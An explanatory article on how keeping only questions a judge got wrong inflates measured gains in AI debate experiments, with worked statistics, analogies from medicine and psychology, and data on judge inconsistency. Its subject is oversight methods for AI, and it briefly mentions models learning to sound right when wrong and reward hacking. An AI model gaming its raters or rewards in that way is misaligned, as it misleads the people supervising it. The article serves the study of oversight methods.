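# Regression to the mean in debate experiments that keep only questions the judge got wrong

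## Why do debate experiments leave out questions the judge can already answer?

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot easily check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018 as a way to train AI. Each debater earns its reward by convincing the judge, but an equally capable opponent can expose its false claims, so the three hoped that telling the truth would be the winning strategy. Theory alone cannot settle whether it is, so researchers have run experiments that compare how often judges choose correctly with and without a debate.

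Debate experiments often leave out easy questions for good reasons, but some ways of doing this distort the result. A judge who got a question wrong may have been unlucky, and might get it right on a second try. If researchers select the questions a judge missed and then show the judge a debate on each, some of the wrong answers will turn right even if the debates don't help. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of cases with unusually high or low results on a noisy measurement to land closer to average on the next one. For example, a student who does unusually badly on one exam will probably do somewhat better on the next, even without extra teaching.

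### What the experiments compare

In a typical experiment, each question comes with two candidate answers. The experimenters know which is right, but the judge does not. Two debaters argue over a few rounds, each for a different answer, and then the judge chooses one. The judge's accuracy is the share of these choices that are correct.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) as debaters. The questions came from QuALITY, a dataset that tests comprehension of long texts, and were about science fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Only the debaters could read the story. They could quote from it, and a program marked whether each quotation was genuine, so the judge had some solid evidence. The judge decided after three rounds, which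 totalled at most 900 words.

A judge's accuracy after a debate means little without a baseline, which is the judge's accuracy with no debate. In this experiment, human judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, against 88% with a debate. AI judges were right 48% of the time without a debate and 76% with one. The human baseline came from a separate batch of 24 questions, because people remember questions they have already seen. Other researchers ask the same judge twice, before and after the debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) did this with little-known scientific and technological developments, and human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Some of that rise may not reflect good judgment, because judges who started at 41.3% would have reached 50% just by tossing a coin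 the second time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also measured human judges before and after, and across 448 debate sessions their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%.

The other common comparison is consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). A single consultant is randomly assigned the right or the wrong answer to defend. The judge can question the consultant, but nobody argues the other side. The researchers meant consultancy as a worst case of the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce whatever they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound right even when it is wrong. With human experts as debaters and consultants, judges answered correctly 84% of the time with debate and 74%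 with consultancy.

Beating consultancy is not very hard. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time, so debate can do better just by misleading the judge less. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) raised this point about their own results in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They tested nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions, and debate beat consultancy on every one. Compared with answering alone, debate clearly helped most judges on tasks where the debaters had a text the judge could not see. Where everyone had the same information, it gave judges weaker than the debaters a small advantage or none. Improving on the judge's unaided answers is therefore the harder test, and the choice of questions matters most there.

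### Room to improve

If a judge already answers 90% of the questions correctly, even a perfect debate can add only 10 points. A debate that corrected half of the judge's mistakes and introduced no new ones would raise accuracy from 90% to 95%, a change that a study with a hundred or so questions could easily miss. For a judge who starts at 50%, correcting the same share of mistakes would add 25 points. Debate can also lower accuracy, and a judge who is nearly always right has many correct answers to be talked out of. Among the AI judges that Carro and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2 rose from about 85% to 90% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 started at about the same level and fell to 79%, although the fall was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

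Before their main experiment, Khan and colleagues tried debate on ten public benchmarks with no hidden information, using GPT-4 as both debaters and judge. On all but one, debate was less accurate than the best of several ways of having GPT-4 answer alone. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Pairing GPT-4 debaters with a weaker judge, Claude 2, did not help either. The GPT-4 judge had scored above 70% unaided on all these datasets, and the team suspected that this was why debate hadn't helped and that it might do better where the judge did badly alone. They then informally tried debate on GPQA, a set of very difficult questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry, on which GPT-4 scored below 40%. It brought no improvement, because the GPT-4 debaters did not know enough to make a persuasive case.

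The idea that harder questions would reveal the benefit of debate began as a hope, and the one quick check gave evidence against it. The team still recommended harder datasets for future work, especially if researchers also trained the debaters. That seems reasonable, but the GPQA trial suggests that although a judge's failure leaves room for improvement, debate can help only if a debater knows more than the judge.

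Later evidence fits this. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a variant of debate in which one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second model agrees or disagrees with it, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of models. The judges in those three could solve 65%, 29% and 13% of the problems by themselves, while the judges in the two pairings where debate made no difference could solve 52% and 59%. The two groups differed in whether the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and in whether the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are few, as the researchers pointed out, but the results don't support the idea that a low judge score alone makes a question set suitable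 for debate.

A second reason to leave out easy questions is that debate is meant for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers the supervisor doesn't already know. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) point out that developers can train with an answer key where one exists, so a method like debate is useful on tasks that have none. They still ran their experiment on mathematics problems with known answers, because otherwise they could not have measured whether debate worked, but they chose problems hard enough that the judge model, working alone, solved only about 66% of them.

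Easy questions can also make a method look good for the wrong reason. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) revisited a 2022 experiment in which people chatting with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model could alone. On the factual questions, people were most accurate when they had not consulted the model at all, and conversations that ended in a right answer were shorter on average than those that ended in a wrong one. This suggests that people answered the questions they could and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy scores well without any checking of the model, but it gives people no protection from the model's mistakes on questions wholly beyond them. Recchia and colleagues therefore wrote two-answer questions on law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language, that unaided people should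 get right not much more than half the time. In a first experiment with 192 participants, people chatting with the model scored 69% and people who also read a short argument for each answer scored 73%, so neither group beat the model alone, which scored 75%.

Cost is another reason to leave these questions out. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that simulates debate training by sampling many arguments and keeping the most successful, spent roughly $500 per question on its debaters. At that price, few teams will want to run debates on questions that leave the judge no room to improve, or "headroom", as the group calls it.

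### Four ways to pick hard questions

Researchers have several ways to get rid of the easy questions, and they differ a good deal in how much luck they let in.

The most direct method is to keep only the questions the judge got wrong. For example, a team might put 1,000 questions to its judge without debate, discard the 700 the judge gets right, then stage debates on the other 300 and have the same judge decide them. A rule that keeps a question only if a judge or model answered it wrongly without debate is a failure filter. The first pass through the 1,000 questions is the filtering run, and the 300 that remain are the retained questions. The filter is meant to select the questions the team wants, those this particular judge cannot answer alone. It also makes the judge's score on the retained questions exactly 0% in the filtering run, regardless of what the judge knows about them.

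A team can instead keep questions that another model, perhaps one of the debaters, got wrong. For its main analysis, Arcadia Alignment chose questions on which its debater model scored below 60%, a looser rule than requiring a wrong answer. With either rule, the judge's own lucky and unlucky guesses don't directly affect which questions stay. The same questions may still be hard for both models, so the filter can work well as a measure of difficulty, but a question that is hard for one model may be easy for another.

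The QuALITY dataset includes a subset of questions, called HARD, selected using human annotators' mistakes. One group of annotators answered each question after only 45 seconds with the text, while others could read for as long as they liked. HARD contains the questions that most of the hurried readers missed and the unhurried ones got right. Michael and colleagues drew on this subset, Khan and colleagues used a stricter version, and the questions in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) carry the same HARD label. The hurried readers were different people from the judges and did a different task, since they saw the story briefly and the judges didn't see it at all. Their mistakes mostly show that skimming the text is not enough to answer a question, which is useful for finding questions with enough substance to debate. They are much weaker evidence of what a given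 judge would answer without help.

Finally, a team can choose a whole dataset on which models score low and keep its questions regardless of who got which ones wrong. Elasky and colleagues looked for the hardest problems they could find with checkable answers. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later account of the work, names four datasets they dropped because their models already got nearly everything right, including the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic and the programming exercises of HumanEval+. Luck has little effect on an average over a hundred or more questions, and no single question is kept or dropped because of one answer. However, the dataset will still contain questions the judge can answer. Good datasets are also hard to find. Elasky and colleagues rejected several others because too many of the official answers were wrong, and *An Approach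 to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) lists choosing tasks among the difficulties of debate research.

Regression to the mean causes the most trouble when the team keeps only questions the judge itself got wrong, because the same judge's luck affects both which questions stay and the answers after the debate. The 300 retained questions in the example include some where the judge holds a firm false belief and would give the same wrong answer every time, and others where it was guessing and happened to be wrong. The team cannot tell them apart from the filtering run, because a single wrong answer looks the same in both cases.

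Suppose that after the debates the judge answers 120 of the 300 retained questions correctly, so its accuracy rises from 0% in the filtering run to 40%. If the judge would have got 30 of them right just by trying again, debate accounts for most of the rise. If it would have got 120 right by trying again, the debates added nothing to the score. The team can't tell which case is closer to the truth from the filtering run or from the judge's 70% accuracy on the original 1,000 questions. It needs to know what the judge would have scored on the retained questions at a second attempt without debate.

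## How can accuracy rise when nothing has changed?

How well a judge does at a second attempt depends on how much of its first performance was luck. Suppose a judge could answer the same question many times without debate and with no memory of its earlier answers. The share of right answers would settle at the question's solve probability for that judge, or p. If p is 0.95, the judge nearly always gets the question right. If p is 0.5, the judge is as likely to be right as wrong. If p is 0.1, something, perhaps a false belief, leads the judge to the wrong answer nine times out of ten.

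In the calculations below, each question's p stays fixed and there is no debate. A new attempt is another answer from the same judge, whatever makes the judge's answers vary.

### The same questions, answered twice

Imagine 1,000 questions with two possible answers each. The judge has a p of 0.95 on 400 of them, 0.5 on another 400 and 0.1 on the remaining 200. On average it will get 380 + 200 + 20 = 600 right, an accuracy of 60%. A failure filter then keeps the 400 it got wrong, and the judge tries those again, still without a debate.

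| Solve probability | Questions | Wrong in the filtering run, so retained | Right at the second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 20 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 180 | 18 |
| All | 1,000 | 400 | 137 |

The judge's recorded score on the 400 retained questions is 0%, but at the second attempt it gets 137 right, or 34.25%. A team that had shown the judge a useless debate between the two attempts would have seen the same rise and might well have credited the debate. That rise is a selection artifact, the part of a measured gain that would appear on the retained questions without any debate.

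The filter partly does what the team wants, because the retained questions are harder for this judge. Questions with a p of 0.5 or 0.1 make up 60% of the original set and 95% of the retained one, and the average p falls from 60% to 34.25%. But the retained questions aren't as hard as a score of 0% suggests, since the judge has at least an even chance of answering correctly on 220 of the 400.

The coin-toss questions supply 100 of the 137 new right answers. The judge rarely gets the easy questions wrong the first time, so few of them are kept. It usually gets the questions with a p of 0.1 wrong again.

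Now suppose the judge answers all 1,000 questions again, including the 600 it got right. It will again get about 600 right, though not exactly the same ones. For any single question, the chance of a wrong answer followed by a right one is (1 − p) × p, and the chance of a right answer followed by a wrong one is p × (1 − p). These are equal, so on average 137 questions change in each direction. The changes cancel out across the full set, but a failure filter removes every question the judge got right the first time, so only the improvements remain visible.

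The opposite filter would make a useless debate look harmful. If the team kept only the 600 questions the judge got right, the judge's recorded score would start at 100% and fall to about 77% (463 correct answers) on the second attempt.

Using more questions doesn't remove the rise. With 400 retained questions, the second score in a real run would usually come within about five points of 34.25%, and with 4,000 it would come closer still. A significance test comparing 0% with 34% would only confirm that the rise was real, not that the debate caused it.

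### A formula for the second score

The same calculation works for any set of questions. A question passes the filter with probability 1 − p, because that is the chance of a wrong answer. It passes the filter and then gets a right answer with probability p(1 − p). The expected score at the second attempt is the average of p(1 − p) over all the original questions, divided by the average of 1 − p. With E for "the average over all the original questions", it is

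E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p].

Two summary figures are enough to work this out. One is m, the mean of p, which is the judge's expected accuracy on the whole set. The other is v, the variance of p, which measures how much the questions differ in difficulty: take each question's distance from m, square it, and average the squares. The bottom of the fraction is 1 − m. The top is E[p] − E[p²], and since the average of p² always equals m² + v, the top comes to m − m² − v. Dividing gives

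expected second score = m − v/(1 − m).

In the running example, the three groups lie 0.35 above, 0.1 below and 0.5 below the mean of 0.6. The average of the squared distances, weighted by group size, is v = 0.103. The formula then gives 0.6 − 0.103/0.4 = 0.3425, the same result as counting question by question.

If every question has the same p, then v is zero and the second score equals m. A judge with a 60% chance on every question would go from 0% on the retained questions back to 60%, because its mistakes were bad luck and the filter did not select harder questions. If instead every p is either 0 or 1, the judge is always right or always wrong on a given question. Then v takes its largest possible value, m(1 − m), and the second score is zero. The failure filter would work as intended, keeping only questions the judge never gets right. Real judges fall between these extremes, so the selection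 artifact can be anything from zero to the judge's whole average accuracy.

This is why an average of 70% wasn't enough to determine whether the judge in the earlier example would get 30 or 120 of its 300 retained questions right just by trying again. It would get 30 right if v is 0.18 and 120 if v is 0.09. A single pass through the questions gives a good estimate of m but almost no information about v.

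### Requiring several failures

One remedy is to ask the judge each question several times and keep only those it gets wrong every time. If the judge has probability p of answering a question correctly, the question is kept after k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. As k grows, this probability shrinks quickly for easy questions and slowly for hard ones.

In the running example, keeping only questions the judge fails on both of two attempts leaves 263: one from the easy group, 100 coin tosses and 162 from the hardest group. The judge gets about 26% of them right on a third attempt. Requiring five failures out of five leaves 131 questions, and the judge gets about 14% of those right on the next attempt. The score never drops below 10%, however many failures the team requires, because that is the judge's chance of getting the hardest questions right. The recorded score is still 0%, so some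 artifact always remains unless the set includes questions the judge never gets right.

Some teams do filter this strictly. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that check medical reasoning step by step, includes a hard subset of 700 cases. One condition for inclusion was that GPT-4o-mini had answered the original question wrongly in all eight attempts. The benchmark tests whether models can find errors planted in the reasoning, so chance in GPT-4o-mini's answers doesn't directly affect the scores. It would in a debate experiment that applied the same rule to its own judge. In the running example, requiring eight wrong answers would leave about 88 questions, and the judge would get nearly 11% of them right on the ninth attempt.

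A team could use a looser rule and keep questions the judge gets wrong in at least two attempts out of three. This keeps 397 questions in the running example, almost as many as the original filter. The recorded score over the three attempts is about 17%, because the judge got some of these questions right once. The score at a new attempt is about 31%, so the artifact is 14 points. Requiring three failures out of three would leave harder questions but a larger artifact of 20 points, since the recorded score would again be zero. The size of the artifact depends more here on how far the filter pushes the recorded score below the judge's true ability than on how hard the questions are.

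### When difficulty varies smoothly

Real questions are more varied than these three groups. Researchers who study AI models' success rates over repeated attempts often describe the spread of p with a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b. The mean is a/(a + b). When a + b is large, most questions have a p close to the mean. When a and b are both below 1, most questions are either very easy or very hard for the model.

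If p follows a beta distribution, the expected score after k failures out of k is

a/(a + b + k).

We can treat a and b as imaginary counts of right and wrong answers that the judge has already given. Each real failure adds one to b. If a and b are both 1, every value of p is equally common and the judge's average is 50%. After one failure the expected score is 1/3, after two it is 1/4, and after five it is 1/7, or about 14%.

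The same result follows from a formula in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), which gives the chance that a model fails a problem k times in a row when p follows a beta distribution. Dividing the chance of k + 1 failures by the chance of k failures gives the chance of failing again, (b + k)/(a + b + k), so the chance of success is a/(a + b + k). The formula also gives the share of questions that survive a filter requiring k failures in a row. For large k, that share falls roughly in proportion to k raised to the power −a.

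To use the formula, a team needs to estimate a and b from several answers per question. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits the curve directly to the number of right answers and attempts on each problem, even when some problems have had more attempts than others. This predicted success over many attempts better than an earlier method that sorted the probabilities into bins. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) starts from a separate prediction of how likely the model is to solve each question and uses a beta distribution for the variation that the prediction misses.

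Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, gave four AI models 24 short attempts at each of 57 olympiad mathematics problems. They fitted a and b separately for each model, then updated the estimate for each problem by adding its successes to a and its failures to b. A problem that a model had failed 24 times out of 24 therefore kept a small estimated chance of success. With so many attempts per problem, this adjustment hardly mattered. The typical error in predicting how many of six further attempts would succeed was 1.04 with the adjustment and 1.06 without it. The adjustment is large for a failure filter based on a single answer, because one answer provides much less evidence.

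The beta distribution may fit less well when judges choose between two answers, which none of this work covers. A model that can't solve an olympiad problem will almost never produce a valid proof by luck, so its p is close to zero, but a judge that knows nothing about a two-choice question still has a p of about 0.5. In a set with many such questions and many that the judge knows, the values of p would form one cluster around 0.5 and another near 1, and no beta distribution has that shape.

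A beta distribution with the same mean and variance as the running example has parameters a ≈ 0.80 and b ≈ 0.53.

| Failures required | Questions kept in the running example | Next score in the running example | Next score with the matching beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 out of 1 | 400 | 34% | 34% |
| 2 out of 2 | 263 | 26% | 24% |
| 3 out of 3 | 196 | 20% | 18% |
| 5 out of 5 | 131 | 14% | 13% |
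| 10 out of 10 | 70 | 10% | 7% |

The scores after one failure must agree because they depend only on the mean and variance. After more failures they differ, because the beta distribution includes some questions with a p close to zero and so has no floor at 10%. The gap is at most about two points for filters of up to five failures, so an imperfect choice of curve has little effect on the scores in this case, provided its mean and variance are right.

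### Galton's tall parents

The effect's name comes from the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, who came across it while studying heredity. He first noticed it in plants. Large seeds produced offspring smaller than themselves on average, and very small seeds produced larger offspring. He wanted similar evidence about people, so he offered prizes for family records and collected the heights of 930 adult children from 205 pairs of parents.

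In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), Galton compared children's heights with their parents'. "Mediocrity" meant the average height, which was 68¼ inches. He multiplied women's heights by 1.08 to make them comparable with men's, then averaged the two parents' heights. On average, the children were only two-thirds as far from the population average as their parents. If the parents' average height was three inches above the population average, their children would typically be two inches above it.

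Galton explained this by saying that a child inherits partly from its parents and partly from more distant ancestors, who together are close to average. He compared the distant ancestors' influence to water poured into wine, which weakens the wine by the same fraction however strong it is.

But he also noticed that the pattern holds in reverse. The parents of an unusually tall man were typically only one-third as far above average as he was. (The fraction is smaller because the average of two parents varies less than the height of one person.) Dilution by ancestors can't explain this, since children pass nothing back to their parents. Galton reasoned that people of ordinary height are so common that an exceptionally tall man is more often the unusual son of fairly ordinary parents than the typical son of exceptional ones.

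That second explanation also applies to the judge. In the running example, more than half of its wrong answers come from questions that aren't especially hard for it, because there are so many of them. The effect also appears in reverse. If a team picked the 400 questions that the judge got wrong at the second attempt and looked up its first answers, 137 of those answers would be right, even though the second attempt couldn't have influenced the first.

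For the judge, the equivalent of Galton's two-thirds is the correlation between its results on two attempts at the same question. This is 1 if the judge always repeats its result and 0 if the first result doesn't help predict the second. It equals v divided by m(1 − m), which in the running example is 0.103/0.24, or about 0.43. A wrong answer counts as 0%, which is 60 points below the judge's average. On the next attempt, the expected score is 0.43 times as far below the average, or about 26 points, which again gives 34%. A less consistent judge has a lower correlation, so its expected score on the next attempt is closer to its average.

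### The same mistake in medicine and psychology

Medical researchers run into this problem because they often enrol patients at their worst. Someone who joins a trial after one very high blood pressure reading will probably have a lower reading next time, with or without treatment. *Regression to the mean* (2005), an article in an epidemiology journal, notes that the effect is more noticeable when measurements contain more error and when researchers follow up only a group selected by its first measurement. A failure filter meets both conditions, because a single right or wrong answer is a very rough measurement of p and the team follows up only the wrong ones.

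One example is a programme in Camden, New Jersey, in which nurses and social workers visited patients with very frequent hospital stays to coordinate their care. Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Health Care Hotspotting*, randomly assigned 800 hospital patients to the programme or to usual care. The share of programme patients admitted to hospital was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after enrolment than in the six months before, but it fell about as much among patients who received usual care. Within 180 days of leaving hospital, 62.3% of the programme group and 61.7% of the usual-care group had been readmitted.

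The entry rules explain the 38-point fall. To join the trial, patients needed at least one other hospital admission in the previous six months, so the "before" figure was 100% by design, just as the judge's recorded score on retained questions is 0% by design. Afterwards, 62% of the patients returned to hospital, so the team would have seen the same fall from a programme with no effect. The direction of the result also depended on the starting period. The chance of admission after enrolment was 29 points higher than in the period from 12 to 18 months before enrolment.

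The comparison with a judge isn't exact, because patients' health really fluctuates, while p in the running example never changes. In both cases, though, the researchers chose a moment or an answer because it was bad, so a later one that they hadn't chosen for that reason was bound to look better on average.

Some psychology studies match the failure filter more closely, because they select people who fail a test. Studies of unconscious learning try to show that people can learn something without being aware of it. Many give participants an awareness test, keep only those who do no better than chance, and check whether they still learned. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, argues that this method is flawed because some of the people who fail the test are aware and scored badly by chance.

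He tested the idea on data from one of his earlier experiments, in which 40 people searched a screen for a letter T among a crowd of Ls. Some layouts were repeated with the T in the same place, and most people became faster at finding it there. To test their awareness, the experimenters replaced the T with another L and asked which quarter of the screen the T should have been in. Guessing would give 25%. The group scored 31% in the first half of this test, but 14 people scored 25% or less. Those 14 had still become faster on the repeated layouts, so the usual method would have counted them as unconscious learners.

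Shanks then looked at how the 14 did in the second half of the same awareness test. If they lacked awareness, they should have stayed at chance. Nine scored higher than before and two scored lower, with an average rise of 8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 14). People who had scored high in the first half fell by about the same amount. When he instead selected low scorers from the second half, he found that they had scored 10 points higher in the first. The correlation between the two halves was 0.37, close to the judge's 0.43 in the running example.

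The mistake is tempting because errors do cancel out in an unselected group. Some people are lucky and others unlucky, so the group's average is about right. Shanks points out that this stops being true once researchers select people by their scores, because bad luck puts some people in the low-scoring group. His extreme case is an awareness test that is no better than a coin toss. It would still divide people into "aware" and "unaware", and the "unaware" group would appear to have learned unconsciously even if everyone in it was fully aware.

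Psychologists disagree about how much of the published evidence this explains. Critics accept that the artifact exists but used simulations to argue that Shanks had overestimated its size. In reply, *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection* defended the view that selecting participants after the fact often creates such artifacts. A similar disagreement could arise over any debate experiment that keeps only questions the judge got wrong and has only one round of answers.

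Shanks also describes an early experiment that avoided the problem. The psychologist Sidis placed cards so far away that participants saw only a blur, then had them guess the letter or number on each one. Their guesses were much better than chance. The distance made every card unreadable, so Sidis didn't have to select the trials on which people happened to report seeing nothing. Regression to the mean therefore can't explain his result. Debate teams that choose a hard dataset and keep all its questions avoid the problem in the same way.

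## Where does the chance in a judge's answer come from?

A judge's solve probability depends on what can vary between attempts, such as the words a model randomly samples or the order in which the answers appear. A team that measures only one of these sources of variation can badly underestimate how many wrong answers would become right without a debate.

Every source of chance matters more when the judge is guessing. A judge that doesn't know which of two answers is right still has to pick one, so something trivial may decide its choice. If there are only two options, switching from the wrong answer always gives the right one, whereas with four the judge may switch to another wrong answer. QuALITY questions come with four answers, but Khan and colleagues kept only the right one and the most tempting wrong one for their debates.

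### Sampling and rounding

A language model writes by giving each possible next token a probability and then picking one. At a temperature setting of 0, it always picks the most probable token, and at higher settings it picks less probable ones more often. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models each question in a four-option general knowledge test ten times. They called a model consistent on a question if at least nine of the ten answers matched. Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model, was consistent on 79% of questions at temperature 0.3 and on 50% at temperature 1, although its accuracy fell only from 64.5% to 61.6%.

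A much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, was consistent on 94% of questions even at temperature 1. It was consistent on about four-fifths of the questions where its most frequent answer was wrong, compared with about one-fifth for the small model. A failure filter would work far better with the large model because it would repeat most of its mistakes.

Setting the temperature to 0 often doesn't remove the variation, although in theory it should. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, traced the problem to rounding. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the total of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions, which changes with the type and number of chips and with how many requests they process together. In one example, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so it wrote "know". In another run, "have" was ahead by a hundredth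 of a percentage point, so the model wrote "have". When a model reasons at length, one early switch can lead to a different conclusion. One reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across twelve hardware and batch settings, and more precise arithmetic removed this variation.

*Give Me FP32* also found that switches happen where the top two tokens are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding hardly affects token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly affects those between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding is therefore much less likely to change a judge's answer when the judge strongly favors one option than when it is guessing.

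Several researchers have measured how often model judges change their verdicts at temperature 0. Their judges compared two chatbot replies instead of picking a factually correct answer, so the figures are only a rough guide to debate. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests. The flip rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini changed its verdict on only a few comparisons, but on those the flip rate was about 40%.

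*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) found much more variation in GPT-4.1's verdicts. Running the same setup again on the same day changed the outcome (a win for either model, or a tie) on 21.2% of requests. The overall score moved by only about one point because the changes nearly cancelled. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. An experiment that kept only the questions the judge got wrong would include only the changes in one direction, so they would not cancel. When GPT-4.1 gave a verdict without reasoning first, only 2% to 7% of outcomes changed, although it also declared far more ties.

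Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two judges to decide 29 comparisons 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on the same comparison. At temperature 0, the rates were 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The two replies in each comparison were deliberately close in quality. Their order varied between trials, so these rates include some effect of order.

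The percentages also measure different things. A judge that departs from its majority verdict 10% of the time will give different verdicts in two runs 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). In the running example, 27% of answers change between two attempts, which is a higher rate than any of these judges showed at temperature 0. But judges in debate experiments often lack the information they need to answer alone, so they may well guess more.

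### Order, wording and answer extraction

Researchers measure the effect of order by showing the same options in different positions and checking whether the judge still picks the same one. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) gave four models four-option questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test. They ran the models at temperature 0 and moved each option through every position. GPT-4.1 mini changed its answer at least once on 20% of questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 23%, Qwen 2.5 7B on 31% and Llama 3.1 8B on 55%.

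Order may not be responsible for all of those changes, since hosted models can also answer the same prompt differently. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) compared pairs of calls that kept the same order with pairs that changed it. For two of three proprietary models, reordering changed the answer about as often as asking again did. In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), reordering changed a model's answer more often the less certain the model was. But Khan and colleagues found cases where GPT-4-Turbo reversed its decision after the answers swapped places and was still more than 98% confident.

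A judge's answer may also depend on how the prompt is worded. Yagubyan wrote a second prompt that asked for the same judgement and found that the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), 92% of a judge's 299 verdicts stayed the same when only the instructions about reasoning and output format changed. Neither figure shows how much the wording itself contributed, because verdicts can also vary between runs of the same prompt.

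Finally, the program that extracts the judge's choice from its written answer can fail. Ayyagari could not extract about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts from free text, and then switched to a format that required the model to fill in a verdict field. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested the common method of searching for a phrase such as "Final answer:" on 36 models. On multiple-choice tests, the method understated the accuracy of Qwen-3 32B by 24 points, mostly because the program found an answer but failed to match it to the correct one.

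Keeping only the questions marked wrong also keeps these errors. Suppose a judge answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the grading program fails to read 2% of the judge's answers and marks them wrong. The filter then keeps the 100 questions the judge got wrong and 18 it got right, so the judge had already answered about 15% of the retained questions correctly. If the debate prompt happens to produce tidier output that the program can read, those 18 will look like successes for debate.

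### Why people are harder to retest

Khan and colleagues examined the wrong decisions that people made after debates and found that inattention contributed to 25% of them. In another 4%, the judge's written explanation supported one answer but the judge accidentally selected the other. The same person might avoid such slips on another day, so they are a source of variation within a judge. There is also variation between judges, because people differ in what they know and how carefully they read.

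To separate the two, a team would have to ask the same person the same question more than once, but memory affects the later answers. Someone who remembers their first answer will probably repeat it, so a guess looks like a firm belief. Someone who suspects that the question has come back because they got it wrong may switch, and when there are only two options, switching from a wrong answer always gives the right one. A retest could therefore score close to 0% or close to 100%, and neither result would be a reliable estimate of p. For this reason, Khan and colleagues used new questions for each human experiment. They also never reused a story that judges had already seen. This left them with 200 usable questions.

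Asking a different person avoids the memory problem but measures variation between people rather than within one person. Suppose half of the judges know the answer to a question and the other half firmly believe the wrong one. None of them would ever change their answer, yet a new judge picked at random would be right half the time. A team could get closer to the variation within one person by asking the same judge about the same fact some weeks later, worded differently and mixed in with many new questions, though the judge may have learned something in the meantime.

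### A judge that always gives the same answer

A selection artifact can occur even if a model judge always gives the same answer to the same prompt. If the team repeats the prompt on the questions it retained, the judge will get 0% accuracy again. But the debate condition adds a transcript to the prompt, and a fragile answer may change regardless of what the transcript contains.

The relevant p is therefore the share of equivalent prompts that the judge answers correctly. Equivalent prompts ask for the same decision and provide the same information. Imagine 100 retained questions. The judge gets 60 of them wrong however they are phrased, and gets the other 40 right with half of the phrasings. Repeating the original prompts gives no right answers, but rephrasing each question once gives about 20, and a useless debate could produce the same gain just by changing the prompt.

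Real judges behave like this. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 model judges the same items twice in the same words and again in different words. For example, one prompt asked "Is this statement factually correct?" and another "Is the following statement accurate?", both with a yes or no answer. The first two columns of figures below show how often four of the judges gave the same answer both times on 250 such statements. The last column shows how these changes in answer could affect a failure filter, assuming that the judge is right 80% of the time and that neither wording is better.

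| Judge | Same wording | Different wording | Retained questions right after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 100% | 95.6% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 95.2% | 12% |
| Gemini Flash | 99.6% | 89.6% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.8% | 88.4% | 29% |

Rewording the prompt changes 4.4% of Claude Haiku's answers. If neither wording is better, half of those changes, or 2.2% of all questions, go from wrong to right. The filter keeps only the 20% of questions that the judge got wrong, so those 2.2% make up 11% of the questions kept. A judge that looks perfectly consistent can therefore gain 11 points on these questions from a change of wording. Rewording had a larger effect when judges rated the coherence of summaries from one to five. Llama 3 8B gave the same rating every time on the same prompt, but only 67% of the time after rewording.

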